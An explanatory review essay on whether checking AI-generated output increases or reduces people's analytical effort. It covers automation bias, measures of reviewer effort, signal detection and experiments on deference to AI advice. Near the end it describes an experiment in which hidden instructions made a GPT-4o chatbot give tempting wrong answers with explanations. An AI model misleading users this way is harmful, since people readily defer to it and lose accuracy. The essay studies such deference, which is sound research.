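# Whether checking AI-generated output increases or reduces users' analytical effort

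## What counts as checking, and how can analytical effort be measured?

People who work with AI spend a growing part of their time reviewing its output. Programmers read generated code, lawyers read generated research, and doctors read suggested diagnoses and draft notes. Much of this material comes from large language models (LLMs) such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which generate text by predicting it piece by piece. LLMs make mistakes, and organisations that use them commonly rely on human reviewers to catch the errors. Whether reviewers succeed depends partly on how hard they think, and it is not obvious whether reviewing makes people think more or less.

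Suppose software reads an emergency patient's chart and suggests a blood clot in the lung. The doctor spends three minutes checking the suggestion against the patient's oxygen level and heart rate, finds that they fit, and agrees. Without the software, she would have spent ten minutes taking the history with no diagnosis in mind, listing possible causes and ruling them out. She has thought less than she would have without the software, but more than if she had clicked "accept" after a few seconds without opening the chart.

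The claim that checking AI output reduces effort is incomplete without a point of comparison. A hospital worried about its doctors losing practice in diagnosis should compare checking with unaided work. If a hospital already uses the software and wants to know whether its doctors' reviews involve any analysis, it should compare checking with accepting the output unread.

The same two baselines apply to results. Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, propose an index of the gain from working together:

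$$CAI^* = \frac{Q_{HA} - \max(Q_H, Q_A)}{\max(Q_H, Q_A)}$$

Here $Q_H$ is how well the person does alone, $Q_A$ how well the AI does alone, and $Q_{HA}$ how well they do together. If the doctor alone is right in 80% of cases, the software in 90% and the pair in 88%, the index is (88 − 90)/90, or about −0.02. The doctor does better than she would unaided, and yet accepting every suggestion unread would have done slightly better still. (Di Santi and Florida have tried the index only in a computer simulation, so it is a useful definition and no evidence about real doctors.)

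Checking, or verification, means any act meant to find out whether an AI output is correct, such as testing it, comparing it with a source or solving the problem independently. Analytical effort means deliberate mental work on the substance of the task. Either can happen without the other. If an AI suggests that a patient has a clot, a doctor can check this with hardly any thought by ordering a scan that settles the question. She can also think hard about the suggestion while looking only for reasons to believe it, which is effort without checking.

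Over-reliance means accepting AI output that is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting AI output that is right. The doctor in the 88% example must have under-relied on the software in some cases, overruling it when it was right. Both terms describe the outcome of a decision rather than the effort that went into it. For example, a doctor who accepts every suggestion without reading it does not over-rely, by this definition, if all the suggestions happen to be correct.

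### Automation bias and complacency

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated recommendation instead of searching for and weighing evidence oneself. It produces two kinds of error. A doctor makes a commission error when she follows wrong advice, such as treating a patient for a clot because software wrongly suggested one. She makes an omission error when she misses a problem because the software didn't warn her, such as a dangerous drug combination that a prescription-screening program failed to flag. Complacency is monitoring a system less closely than the task requires, usually after it has worked well.

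Both terms come from research on people who supervise automatic equipment in cockpits and industrial control rooms. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which is mainly about process plants, is the classic statement of the problem. Engineers install an automatic controller because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that it is working properly. Bainbridge gave several reasons why this works badly. Even a highly motivated person can keep their attention for only about half an hour on a display where very little happens. When a computer processes more factors more quickly than a person can follow, the operator cannot check its decisions as they are made and can only judge whether they look acceptable. Operators also stop monitoring effectively when the equipment has run acceptably for a long time, which fits later researchers' definition of complacency.

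Plants commonly required operators to keep a written log to make them pay attention, but Bainbridge objected that "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are". She also described a 1980 study by Ephrath in which performance got worse with a computer aid. The operators still made the decisions themselves, and checking the computer made their workload greater than it would have been without the aid.

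Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the studies that followed. They found complacency when people had several tasks at once and manual work competed with the automated task for attention. It affected experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not remove it. Automation bias also affected both experts and novices, whether they worked alone or in teams, and neither training nor instructions prevented it. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that the two overlap and that attention is central to both. Their review predates LLMs, so it is not direct evidence of how people review AI text, but it gives good reason to expect similar failures.

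### Measures of effort and what they miss

Nobody can observe analytical effort directly. Researchers record things that usually accompany it, and each of those things can also occur without it.

In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) recorded several of these measures together, which makes the gaps between them easy to see. Their 180 participants each read three AI answers to everyday problems with explicit requirements, such as choosing a smart lock and arranging its installation. Two of the three answers each broke one requirement. For example, one proposed a lock that would take two weeks to arrive when it had to be installed within one. Half the participants first answered two questions from the assistant about their preferences, and the other half got the AI's answers straight away. Because everyone reviewed AI output, the experiment compares two ways of reviewing it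 but doesn't show how either compares with unaided work.

The easiest way to measure checking is to ask people about it. In *Understanding Student Use of Large Language Models Across Computer Science Subfields* (2026), between 93% and 100% of the students who used an LLM on a given assignment reported verifying its output in at least one way. The most common way was "manual reasoning", which might mean reworking the problem on paper or just reading the answer and finding that it sounds right. In *Less Deliberate in Teams* (2026), students reported no verification 12% of the time on individual assignments and 33% of the time on team assignments. Self-reports also tend to match behaviour only loosely. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) cites work by Dang, King and Inzlicht, who found correlations of only about 0 to 0.20 between self-reports and behavioural measures of the same trait. At a correlation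 of 0.20, one measure accounts for 4% of the variation in the other. They studied traits such as self-control and risk preference, so their result is a reason for caution about self-reports in general, not an estimate of how accurately people report checking.

In the study by Zheng and colleagues, participants' descriptions of their own habits were a poor guide to how well they checked. Of the 180 participants, 143 said they always or often check an AI's details and weigh the options on their own. Yet participants named the planted mistake in only about a third of the faulty answers. Ratings of mental demand were no better as a guide. People who had answered the assistant's questions reviewed about a quarter faster than the others, but rated the review as about equally demanding. Either the rating was too coarse to detect the change, or the time they saved had involved little demanding work.

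Time on task depends less on participants' memory. In the same experiment, participants who had answered the assistant's questions spent an average of 55 seconds reading each of its answers, compared with 81 seconds for the rest. They also accepted 52% of the faulty answers unchanged, compared with 39%, so less time went with less scrutiny. But the quicker readers had already thought about the options while answering the questions, and Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that familiarity may explain some of the speed. A second comparison, within that group, suggests a bigger problem with using time to measure scrutiny. Participants spent about as long on an answer whether its mistake lay in a topic the assistant had asked about or in some other topic, but they named the mistake in 23% of answers when the assistant had asked about the topic and in 37% when it had not.

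Review time is an imprecise measure of analytical effort, because a long review may include a phone call and a short one may be the work of an expert. Very short times are more informative, since nobody can analyse a page in two seconds. In *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), who are developing a commercial test of AI skills, leave time out of their scores. Rewarding speed would favour candidates who submit the AI's output unread, because they always finish first.

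Software can log which sources a reviewer opens. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) combined such logs, covering links followed and independent searches, with participants' own accounts of what they had used. A log can prove that someone opened a page, but not that they read it or that it was the right place to look. Zheng and colleagues built their faulty answers so that every paragraph reported its source accurately but the answer conflicted with the user's own requirements. A participant who opened the source behind the two-week delivery would have seen that it did say two weeks. Rereading the brief would have exposed the mistake, but a count of sources does not record rereading.

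People can change a text without finding its mistakes, though edits seem like stronger evidence of checking because someone who makes them has presumably read the text. Participants who got their answers straight away asked for changes to 61% of the faulty ones, but their requests named the actual mistake in only 38%. The other requests were mostly for an option that better suited their taste or for more information. Some edits require no understanding of the text, and Peh and colleagues count purely mechanical edits among the low-effort strategies that a test-taker can use to pass off AI work as checked.

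Tests of code have a similar weakness, because a test covers only the behaviour its author thought of, and running one takes a click. Peh and colleagues cite research in which about a third of programming students struggled to explain code they had submitted, including many whose code passed every test. Their approach is to switch the AI off after a candidate submits the work and then ask short questions about it. This comes closer to measuring analysis than counting edits does, but it measures comprehension rather than correctness, and a person can fully understand an answer that is wrong.

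Eye trackers and body sensors are meant to measure analytical effort more directly. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes monitoring as a sequence in which a person attends to a cue, detects it and interprets it. An eye tracker records something close to the first step. Gaze data can therefore rule analysis out, since a doctor who never looked at the oxygen level did not weigh it during that review. But evidence that she looked doesn't establish that she analyzed it, because a person can look at a number and take nothing in, which is also why control-room logs were useless. Heart rate and similar signals respond to stress, fatigue and time pressure as well as to thought, and they don't show what the person was thinking about.

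*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) separates perceived, behavioural and effective oversight because people can feel careful, and do many things that look careful, but still miss the error. To measure whether checking is effective, researchers place known mistakes, called seeded errors, in the material. The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer identifies as wrong.

Even this number depends on what counts as catching a mistake. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, participants who got their answers straight away named the mistake in writing for 38% of the faulty answers and marked the faulty paragraph for change in 43%. When the researchers later explained each mistake, these participants said they had noticed it in 50% of cases, and had noticed or at least suspected something in 73%. Hindsight probably raised the last two figures.

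The kind of error matters at least as much. In a pilot with 21 people, six spotted a broken requirement and only one spotted a factual claim that contradicted its source. A hospital that planted only obvious errors would overestimate how well its staff catch them in general. Peh and colleagues therefore plant omissions and unsupported additions, which earlier studies found to be common in machine-written summaries.

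Seeding errors can also change the behavior it is meant to measure. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising the rate of computer failures to keep operators alert, because the operators would then stop trusting the computer. People also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare (the prevalence effect), so a test with many errors can overstate the share that the same people would catch in ordinary work. Finally, the number of errors caught doesn't measure effort, because an expert may see at a glance a mistake that a novice misses after an hour of work.

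### Catch rate, false alarm rate and signal detection

A reviewer who rejects everything has a perfect catch rate. Any sensible measure must therefore include the false alarm rate, the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly identifies as wrong. Signal detection theory combines the two rates in a way that separates how well a reviewer can tell wrong outputs from correct ones and how much evidence the reviewer wants before calling something wrong. It uses two quantities:

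$$d' = z(\text{catch}) - z(\text{false alarm})$$

$$c = -\frac{z(\text{catch}) + z(\text{false alarm})}{2}$$

The function $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so $z$(50%) is 0, $z$(80%) is 0.84 and $z$(20%) is −0.84. The formulas are based on a model in which every output gives the reviewer some impression of wrongness. Wrong outputs give a stronger impression on average, but impressions vary, so the bell curves for wrong and right outputs overlap. The distance between the curves' centres is $d'$, and a reviewer with a $d'$ of 0 cannot tell wrong outputs from right ones. The reviewer rejects any output whose impression of wrongness exceeds a threshold, and $c$ is the position of that threshold relative to the midpoint between the two centres. A reviewer with a positive $c$ rejects an output only on strong evidence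 of error.

Suppose reviewer A catches 80% of wrong outputs and raises false alarms on 20% of correct ones. Then $d'$ is 0.84 + 0.84, or about 1.68, and $c$ is 0. Reviewer B catches 50% and raises false alarms on 5%. Since $z$(5%) is about −1.645, $d'$ is 0 + 1.645, or about 1.65, and $c$ is half of that, about 0.82. The last two columns of the table apply these rates to 100 outputs, of which 10 are wrong.

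| Reviewer | Catch rate | False alarm rate | $d'$ | $c$ | Errors missed (of 10) | Correct outputs rejected (of 90) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0 | 2 | 18 |
| B | 50% | 5% | 1.65 | 0.82 | 5 | 4.5 |

A and B tell correct outputs from errors about equally well, but B accepts outputs more readily, so A looks far better on catch rate alone. B lets through more than twice as many errors as A but judges more of the 100 outputs correctly (about 90, compared with about 80).

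Which reviewer has the better threshold depends on the stakes. Peh and colleagues give the standard formula for the best threshold, expressed as a likelihood ratio. The ratio is how many times more likely an impression must be to come from a wrong output than from a correct one before the reviewer should reject the output.

$$\beta^* = \frac{\Pr(\text{correct})}{\Pr(\text{wrong})} \times \frac{\text{stake in judging a correct output rightly}}{\text{stake in judging a wrong output rightly}}$$

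With 10 wrong outputs in 100, the first fraction is 9. Reviewer A's line sits at a ratio of 1, which is ideal if it matters nine times as much to judge a wrong output rightly as a correct one. Reviewer B's line sits at about 3.9, which is ideal if it matters about 2.3 times as much. A's line is surely better when the error is a missed clot in the lung, while B's may be fine when it is a clumsy sentence in an internal memo. To improve, a reviewer with a low $d'$ needs more knowledge or better evidence, while one whose $c$ is too high for the stakes needs to become more suspicious.

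Accuracy figures can miss changes in how people judge evidence, as an experiment by Benk and Miller (2026) shows in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*. In the experiment, 290 people judged whether sets of words contained a given theme, some without help and others with an AI that was right 70% of the time. Overall accuracy and $d'$ did not differ significantly between the versions of the task. But participants who received the AI's recommendation had a lower $c$ than those without AI, so they accepted weaker evidence that a theme was present. The lower $c$ does not show that they were readier to accept AI output, because a "hit" here means finding a theme, not catching an AI error. Participants who explored the evidence without a recommendation had about the same $c$ as people without AI. They took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for those who got only a recommendation, with no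 significant gain in accuracy.

Even with signal detection, however, effort still needs to be measured. A reviewer might have exactly the same ability and line as A but read only half of the outputs and accept the rest unread. Their catch rate would fall to 40% and their false alarm rate to 10%, giving a $d'$ of about 1.03 and a $c$ of about 0.77. These scores would make the reviewer look less able and more trusting than A, when the only difference is that they skipped half the work. Detecting this would take reading times or gaze data.

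Small numbers are the other practical difficulty. If a reviewer catches all three seeded errors, the catch rate is 100% and $z$ is infinite. The usual correction, which Peh and colleagues recommend, adds one half to the number caught and one to the number seeded, so three out of three becomes 3.5/4, or 87.5%, and two out of three becomes 2.5/4, or 62.5%. Missing a single error therefore changes $d'$ by about 0.83, half of reviewer A's score.

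## Do people think less when their work shifts from doing to checking?

The best-known evidence is a survey by researchers at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 319 people who use generative AI at work at least once a week to describe three tasks they had done with it. After removing vague and duplicate answers, they had 936 tasks, from writing blog posts to looking up laws. For each task, participants said whether they had thought critically and rated how much effort six kinds of thinking had taken compared with working without AI. The ratings therefore don't show how that effort compares with accepting the output unread.

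Participants reported critical thinking in 555 of the 936 tasks, or 59%, and much of what they described was checking. Of the 319 participants, 125 described checking the output against clear criteria, such as whether code ran without errors, and 114 compared it with outside sources. Only 23 mentioned examining the sources the AI had cited. Reasons for not thinking critically included trusting the tool (83 people), not knowing enough to judge the answer (58), having a trivial task (55) and lacking time (44). One sales representative used AI to meet a daily quota and had little time to think about the results.

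The six kinds of thinking come from Bloom's taxonomy, a classification of learning goals. Participants could skip any that did not apply to a task, so the totals differ.

| Kind of thinking | Tasks rated | Less effort with AI | About the same | More effort with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling knowledge | 782 | 562 (72%) | 191 (24%) | 29 (4%) |
| Comprehension | 849 | 668 (79%) | 139 (16%) | 42 (5%) |
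| Application | 768 | 532 (69%) | 201 (26%) | 35 (5%) |
| Analysis | 753 | 539 (72%) | 184 (24%) | 30 (4%) |
| Synthesis | 825 | 626 (76%) | 156 (19%) | 43 (5%) |
| Evaluation | 764 | 423 (55%) | 221 (29%) | 120 (16%) |

AI saved people effort least often on evaluation, which includes quality checking. Participants said evaluation took more effort with AI in 120 tasks, compared with 29 for recalling knowledge. But they said it took less effort in 423 tasks, so evaluation was still usually easier with AI.

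Lee and colleagues conclude that effort shifts from gathering information to verifying it, and from doing a task to overseeing it. Their evidence is mainly participants' free-text responses. For example, 111 participants mentioned that AI made information easier to fetch, and 56 that its answers could be wrong and needed verifying. The ratings support the weaker claim that evaluation may well take up a larger share of the remaining thinking, but in about five out of six tasks, people did not report putting more effort into evaluation than they would have without AI.

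The survey also covered confidence. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were in the AI's ability to do the task, in their own ability to do it, and in their ability to evaluate the output. Lee and colleagues then used a logistic regression to estimate how the odds of critical thinking varied with each rating when the others stayed the same. The coefficient was −0.69 for confidence in the AI, 0.26 for confidence in oneself and 0.31 for confidence in evaluating the output. Each extra point of confidence multiplies the odds by $e$ raised to the coefficient:

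$$e^{-0.69} \approx 0.50 \qquad e^{0.26} \approx 1.30 \qquad e^{0.31} \approx 1.36$$

One more point of confidence in the AI is therefore associated with half the odds of reporting critical thinking. For a worker with a 60% chance of reporting it, the odds would drop from 1.5 to 0.75, and the chance to about 43%. The evidence for the two positive coefficients is weaker, because their p-values (0.026 and 0.046) are fairly close to the usual cut-off of 0.05.

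Lee and colleagues say that their analysis does not establish causation, so these numbers do not show that trust in AI makes people think less. The influence could run the other way, with people losing confidence in the tool because they inspect its output closely and find mistakes. Easy tasks could also explain the pattern, since they give people good reason to trust the AI and little to think about. In either case, persuading workers to trust the tool less might not make them think more.

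The other difficulty is that the study relies on self-report. Participants had to compare each task with an imagined version that they had not done. Lee and colleagues also noticed that some people confused "the tool was easy to use" with "I thought less", especially when they liked the result. A rating of "less effort" could equally come from a worker who thought just as carefully with better support or from one who left the thinking to the tool. The 59% figure may be too high, because the researchers showed participants examples of critical thinking, such as verifying code, before asking whether they had done any.

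### What people say about checking, and what they do

Other surveys have asked more directly about checking. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, asked a representative US sample an open question in May 2025 and received 890 usable answers. About 75% said they check at least sometimes, including 13% who said they always do, and 24% said they check rarely or never. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed people online in German-speaking countries. Of the 187 respondents who used LLMs, 38% said they always verify the output, 51% said they do so selectively and 11% said they never do. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), 94.7% of respondents said they verify some answers but not all, 39 said they never verify and 14 said they always do.

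The share of people who say they always check thus ranges from about 1% to 38%. Differences between countries or years are unlikely to explain such a wide range. Ryser and colleagues recruited through their university and LinkedIn, and some of their participants lost trust in ChatGPT after the survey itself showed them an example of a hallucination (a plausible but false output). People also use "always" loosely, as some who told Ryser and colleagues that they always verify also admitted to relying uncritically on AI-written summaries.

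The surveys agree more on why people check. Respondents check when an answer matters for work or study, when a mistake would embarrass them, or when they have seen the AI get things wrong. *Alignment Debt* (Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys, 2025) reports that among surveyed AI users in Kenya and Nigeria, 91.5% of those who had trouble with unreliable output said they verify, compared with 80.8% of the others. People who don't check mostly say that the task is unimportant, that the tool has earned their trust, or that checking would cancel out the time saved. About 11% of the answers that Kelley and colleagues received described checking only when something looks suspicious or contradicts what the person already knows. Kelley and colleagues point out that people who check this way won't check errors that look right. A quarter of respondents described checking by comparing the answer with other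 sources, usually through a search engine.

Two surveys found little or no link between people's general trust in AI and how much they scrutinize its answers. In *Verification Without Distrust*, Pyae (2026) surveyed 153 chatbot users, mostly students, and 67% agreed that they double-check information before acting on it. The correlation between checking and general trust in the chatbot's answers was 0.01, which Pyae presents as a challenge to the idea that trusting people check less. Lee and colleagues also found that general trust in AI did not predict whether people thought critically. However, they found that confidence in the AI's ability to do the particular task did predict it, and Pyae did not measure that confidence.

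In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six factual questions, each with a chatbot's answer already on the screen. The chatbot was wrong about half the time. Participants could open a web search with a button next to the answer, and they earned a small bonus for correct answers. A browser extension recorded every page they visited. For every question, 82 participants (41%) opened at least one page that was not an AI tool. Another 63 (32%) never opened one, and the remaining 54 did so for some questions but not all.

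Ordinary users probably check less than these participants did. The participants knew that the extension was recording them, and the search button was a reminder to check. Yazan and colleagues had also removed people who rushed through the survey and agreed with the chatbot every time, which is sensible data cleaning but excludes some of those who checked least. But a person who opened no ordinary web page might have asked a second chatbot or questioned the first one further. Only 13% of participants did none of these things, so the share who "never check" depends heavily on whether asking an AI counts as checking.

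Participants were no more likely to open a web page when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right. Their general trust in chatbots mattered far more, and those with higher trust opened pages much less often, contrary to what Pyae's survey would suggest. Opening more pages was not associated with more correct answers, partly because the researchers had chosen the most common misleading answer in search results as the chatbot's wrong answer. Only 1% of the ordinary web pages that participants visited were links the chatbot had supplied.

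The gap between what people say and do is clearest when the same people provide evidence of both, as in the experiment by Zheng and colleagues. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) similarly compares what people said they use AI for with chat histories they donated. When one of a person's three most common uses was treating the model as an authority on personal questions, that person ranked this use near the bottom or left it out 49% of the time, compared with 19% for other uses. People seem to under-report deferring to AI, and they may over-report checking it for the same reason.

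Experiments on AI advice more often examine whether people rely on an answer than whether they check it. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed research relevant to chatbots that companies, hospitals and other organisations offer to the public. All 18 studies it classified examined whether people relied on the AI's answer, but only six examined whether people verified it. Measuring reliance doesn't show whether people checked, because a person can reject a wrong answer without checking anything, or check it and still miss the error. The paper also describes a study that recorded how 77 people worked with an LLM that gave them some false information. Those who relied on it too much tended to paste in whole paragraphs and skip reading the task first, and sometimes accepted a false claim after visibly hesitating over it.

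### Effort recorded directly

Researchers have timed programmers and doctors who work with AI, but they have measured reviewers' effort longest in translation. Many translators now correct a machine's draft instead of starting from the original, which is called post-editing. *Evaluating MT Systems* (2022) describes how the post-editor reads the draft alongside the source text, works out what has to change and then makes the changes. Only the last step involves typing, so researchers distinguish three kinds of effort, which *Time Is Effort* (2025) sets out: temporal (the time taken), technical (keystrokes and edits) and cognitive (thinking). They estimate cognitive effort from pauses in typing, eye movements or translators' running commentary on their own thoughts.

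Checking generally takes less time than doing the work. *Time Is Effort* cites studies from 2009 to 2013 in which post-editing (correcting machine translations) made translators more productive than translating from scratch, and could also improve the final text. Translation systems were much weaker then, so the time saved is probably greater now.

Whether translators also think less is harder to establish. *Assessing Post-editing Effort in the English-Hindi Direction* (2021) found that translators paused an average of 31 times per segment of text when they worked from scratch and 12 times when they post-edited. But a pause is a gap in typing, so people who type less have fewer pauses, however hard they think during each one. The length of the pauses did not discernibly differ between the two conditions. Length may be the better guide, since *Estimating post-editing effort* (2019) reports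 that long pauses go with passages that demand more thought. By that measure, the 2021 study gives no clear sign that translators thought less when post-editing.

Post-editors also have advantages that most users of AI lack: the complete source text beside the draft, the skill to compare the two, and a client who pays for a correct translation. An office worker with an AI-written market summary may have none of these, so the effort post-editors put into checking is probably near the upper end of what to expect from other users.

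The drop in effort is easier to see when people gather information. Yazan and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people did 24 search tasks with both a chatbot and an ordinary search engine. With the chatbot, participants clicked less and spent less time but did about equally well. In another experiment, chatbot users visited fewer outside websites, again without doing worse. When the subject was medicine, though, people with access to AI checked facts less often and answered less accurately than people without it.

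Unlike a survey, a writing experiment can test whether using AI causes people to think less. Georgiou (2025), in *ChatGPT produces more "lazy" thinkers*, randomly assigned participants to write an argumentative text with or without ChatGPT. Those who used it scored significantly lower on a questionnaire about their mental effort, attention and depth of thought. Random assignment establishes the direction of influence, but the questionnaire measures only how hard participants said they had thought.

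The brain recordings in *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025) seem to avoid that problem. In this much-debated study, Kosmyna and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab used scalp electrodes to record the brain's electrical activity (electroencephalography, or EEG) while 54 people wrote essays. Eighteen used ChatGPT, eighteen used a search engine and eighteen had no help. After three sessions, 18 participants returned for a fourth, in which the ChatGPT users wrote unaided and the unaided writers used ChatGPT. According to *PAUSE* (2026), the ChatGPT group had the weakest connectivity (statistical coupling between signals from different parts of the brain), felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble recalling what they had written. Some of these effects persisted when they later wrote without help.

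Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, raise serious doubts about these findings. They calculate that a study of this design would need about 159 participants to have a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, though many researchers accept an 80% chance, which requires fewer people. Some comparisons by essay topic used only two to four essays per group. The analysis also involved up to 1,000 statistical tests, and Kosmyna and colleagues don't clearly describe how they corrected for this. Without correction, 1,000 tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce about 50 false positives even if ChatGPT had no effect.

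The meaning of the recordings is also in dispute. Kosmyna and colleagues counted a connection as significant when it was stronger in one group than in another, so a low count does not mean that a group's brain activity was weak overall. By the same method, the ChatGPT group had more of these connections than the unaided group in one frequency band. Stanković and colleagues add that lower connectivity could reflect a change of strategy or lower motivation. The memory result may simply reflect that people are poor at quoting sentences they did not write. The search-engine group could quote their essays about as well as the unaided group, which does not fit the idea that every outside aid weakens engagement.

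The study is also limited because participants wrote essays instead of reviewing them, which better statistics would not fix. At most, the recordings suggest that people engage less when they draft with ChatGPT. They provide little evidence about how hard people think when they check a finished text for errors.

### What moves, and whether the total falls

People spend less effort gathering information and drafting, and inspecting output takes up more of the remaining work. Some effort also moves to the start of the task, because people have to work out what to ask for. In Lee and colleagues' survey, 45 participants said that putting their needs into a prompt took extra effort. Anthropic's *AI fluency index* shows a similar pattern in real conversations with Claude. When a conversation produced an artifact such as a document or a program, users were 14.7 percentage points more likely to clarify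 their goal than in other conversations, but 3.7 points less likely to check facts. Chat logs don't capture checking done outside the chat, and the two sets of conversations may have differed in other ways.

People can spend more time checking and still do less work overall. Suppose an analyst takes an hour to write a market summary unaided, spending 45 minutes on gathering and drafting and 15 on checking. With AI, she spends 5 minutes on instructions and 30 on checking. Her checking time has doubled, but her total has fallen to 35 minutes. The total would rise only if instructing and checking together took more than an hour. This does happen, and one participant told Lee and colleagues that fitting generated code into his existing code had taken more effort than writing it himself.

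For everyday writing and research, total effort most likely falls. The survey ratings, the search experiments and Georgiou's experiment all support this, and because their weaknesses differ, a single flaw is less likely to explain all the results. Translation also takes less time, but it is unclear whether translators think less. The size of the fall is unknown, and so is how much of it matters. Part of it comes from work people no longer need to do, such as typing a first draft, and part comes from checks they skip. To separate the two, researchers would have to record the same people doing similar tasks with and without AI, and plant errors in the AI's output.

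## Why does fluent output get less scrutiny?

People often skip a check because nothing prompts them to make one. A common view in psychology is that people think quickly and intuitively by default, and start to deliberate when they notice a conflict or feel unsure. An AI answer can keep that doubt from arising. Suppose a doctor can't remember how far to reduce a drug's dose for a patient with weak kidneys. Without AI, she would realize she didn't know and look the dose up. If she asks an AI, she gets a complete answer at once. It feels familiar because it reads easily and uses terms she knows. She takes that familiarity as a sign that the answer is right, so she doesn't feel the doubt that would have led her to check a reference book.

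Psychologists call this ease of reading and understanding "processing fluency", or just "fluency". But the doctor might skip the check for other reasons. One is anchoring, in which the first answer a person sees pulls their later judgement towards it. A bare "5 mg" could anchor her, just as a polished paragraph could. She might also trust the AI because it has usually been right, in which case skipping the check could be a sensible use of her time.

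These explanations make different predictions. If fluency matters, changing only the wording should change how often people check. If anchoring matters, the doctor should be better at resisting a wrong dose when she settles on her own answer first. If people's trust is reasoned, it should depend on the AI's track record and not on its prose. The cleanest test of fluency would show people the same wrong answer from the same source, in smooth prose and in clumsy prose. The best-known recent experiments don't do this, so they are better evidence of how much people defer to AI than of why they defer.

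### Fewer "I don't know" answers

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, came close to measuring doubt by counting how often people declined to answer. In five experiments with 3,132 participants, they asked six hard questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Everyone could decline to answer. Some participants had access to an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, and the researchers chose questions it nearly always got wrong. In experiment 1a, these participants queried the live model. The later experiments used its recorded replies, which appeared automatically in experiment 4. In experiments 2 to 4, the researchers paid some participants for accuracy.

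| Experiment | Paid for accuracy | "I don't know" without AI | "I don't know" with AI | Correct without AI | Correct with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | No | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | No | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

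Across the unpaid groups in experiments 2 to 4, the share of correct answers was 27.5% without AI and 9.2% with it. If the AI had only replaced blanks with wrong guesses, that share would have stayed the same. Some people must therefore have given up answers they would otherwise have got right.

Only experiment 2 measured confidence, on a scale from 0 to 100. Unpaid participants averaged 29.6 without AI and 75.9 with it. The claim in the paper's abstract that confidence "nearly doubled" fits the paid groups (37.7 without AI and 73.5 with it) but understates the difference between the unpaid ones.

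Unpaid participants who used AI scored between 7% and 11%, about what they would have scored by copying its replies. Under the researchers' answer key, one of the 18 recorded replies was acceptable (that the turtle in the animated film *Momo* is green) and another was half right (white football shirts, but with blue trim instead of red). Someone who copied every reply would therefore have scored about 6% on average, or 11% if the half-right reply counted.

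The paid participants earned 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining. For someone with a probability $p$ of being right, the average value of answering, in cents, is

$$10p - 10(1-p) = 20p - 10$$

so answering pays only when $p$ is above 50%. Paid participants with AI were right far less often than that, and yet they answered at least 92% of the questions. In experiment 4, their results work out at an average loss of about 39 cents over the six questions, compared with about 4 cents for paid participants without AI.

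Payment still helped. Paid participants asked for advice less often than unpaid ones (4.9 versus 5.4 times out of six in experiment 2, and 4.5 versus 5.3 in experiment 3). Among participants with AI, those who were paid gave more correct answers in all three experiments. In experiment 4 participants could not avoid seeing the advice, so the paid ones must have overruled it more often. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that payment would encourage "I don't know" answers less when AI was available, but it had a similar, small effect with and without AI.

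Marcoccia and colleagues argue that because the advice was nearly always wrong, the fall in "I don't know" answers cannot reflect sensible reliance on a reliable tool. That seems too strong, because participants could not have known that the researchers had picked questions the model would fail. Someone whose chatbot is usually right about films could reasonably expect it to be right again. The study shows that deferring usually led to wrong answers, but not whether it was unreasonable given what people knew.

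The experiments also do not show that AI makes people less accurate in general. When the researchers tested GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed on the hardest question but were often right on the others. If the AI's advice had been good, the same fall in "I don't know" answers might have been an improvement. And because participants saw almost no correct replies, the experiments cannot measure how often people reject correct ones. Payment may have made people better at spotting errors or merely more suspicious of everything the AI produced.

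### Following right and wrong advice

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) mixed right and wrong advice, which makes it possible to tell whether people are separating good advice from bad or distrusting all of it. In three experiments, they gave 1,372 participants problems that have a tempting wrong answer. In the classic example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult a chatbot built on GPT-4o. On each problem, hidden instructions made it give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation.

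In the first experiment, people without AI solved 46% of the problems. Those with AI solved 71% when it was set to be right and 32% when it was set to be wrong, though they consulted it on only about half of the problems. The AI was wrong about half the time, so the AI group solved roughly 51% overall. Their average confidence was 77%, compared with 65% for people without AI, so they were about 12 points more confident but only about 5 points more accurate.

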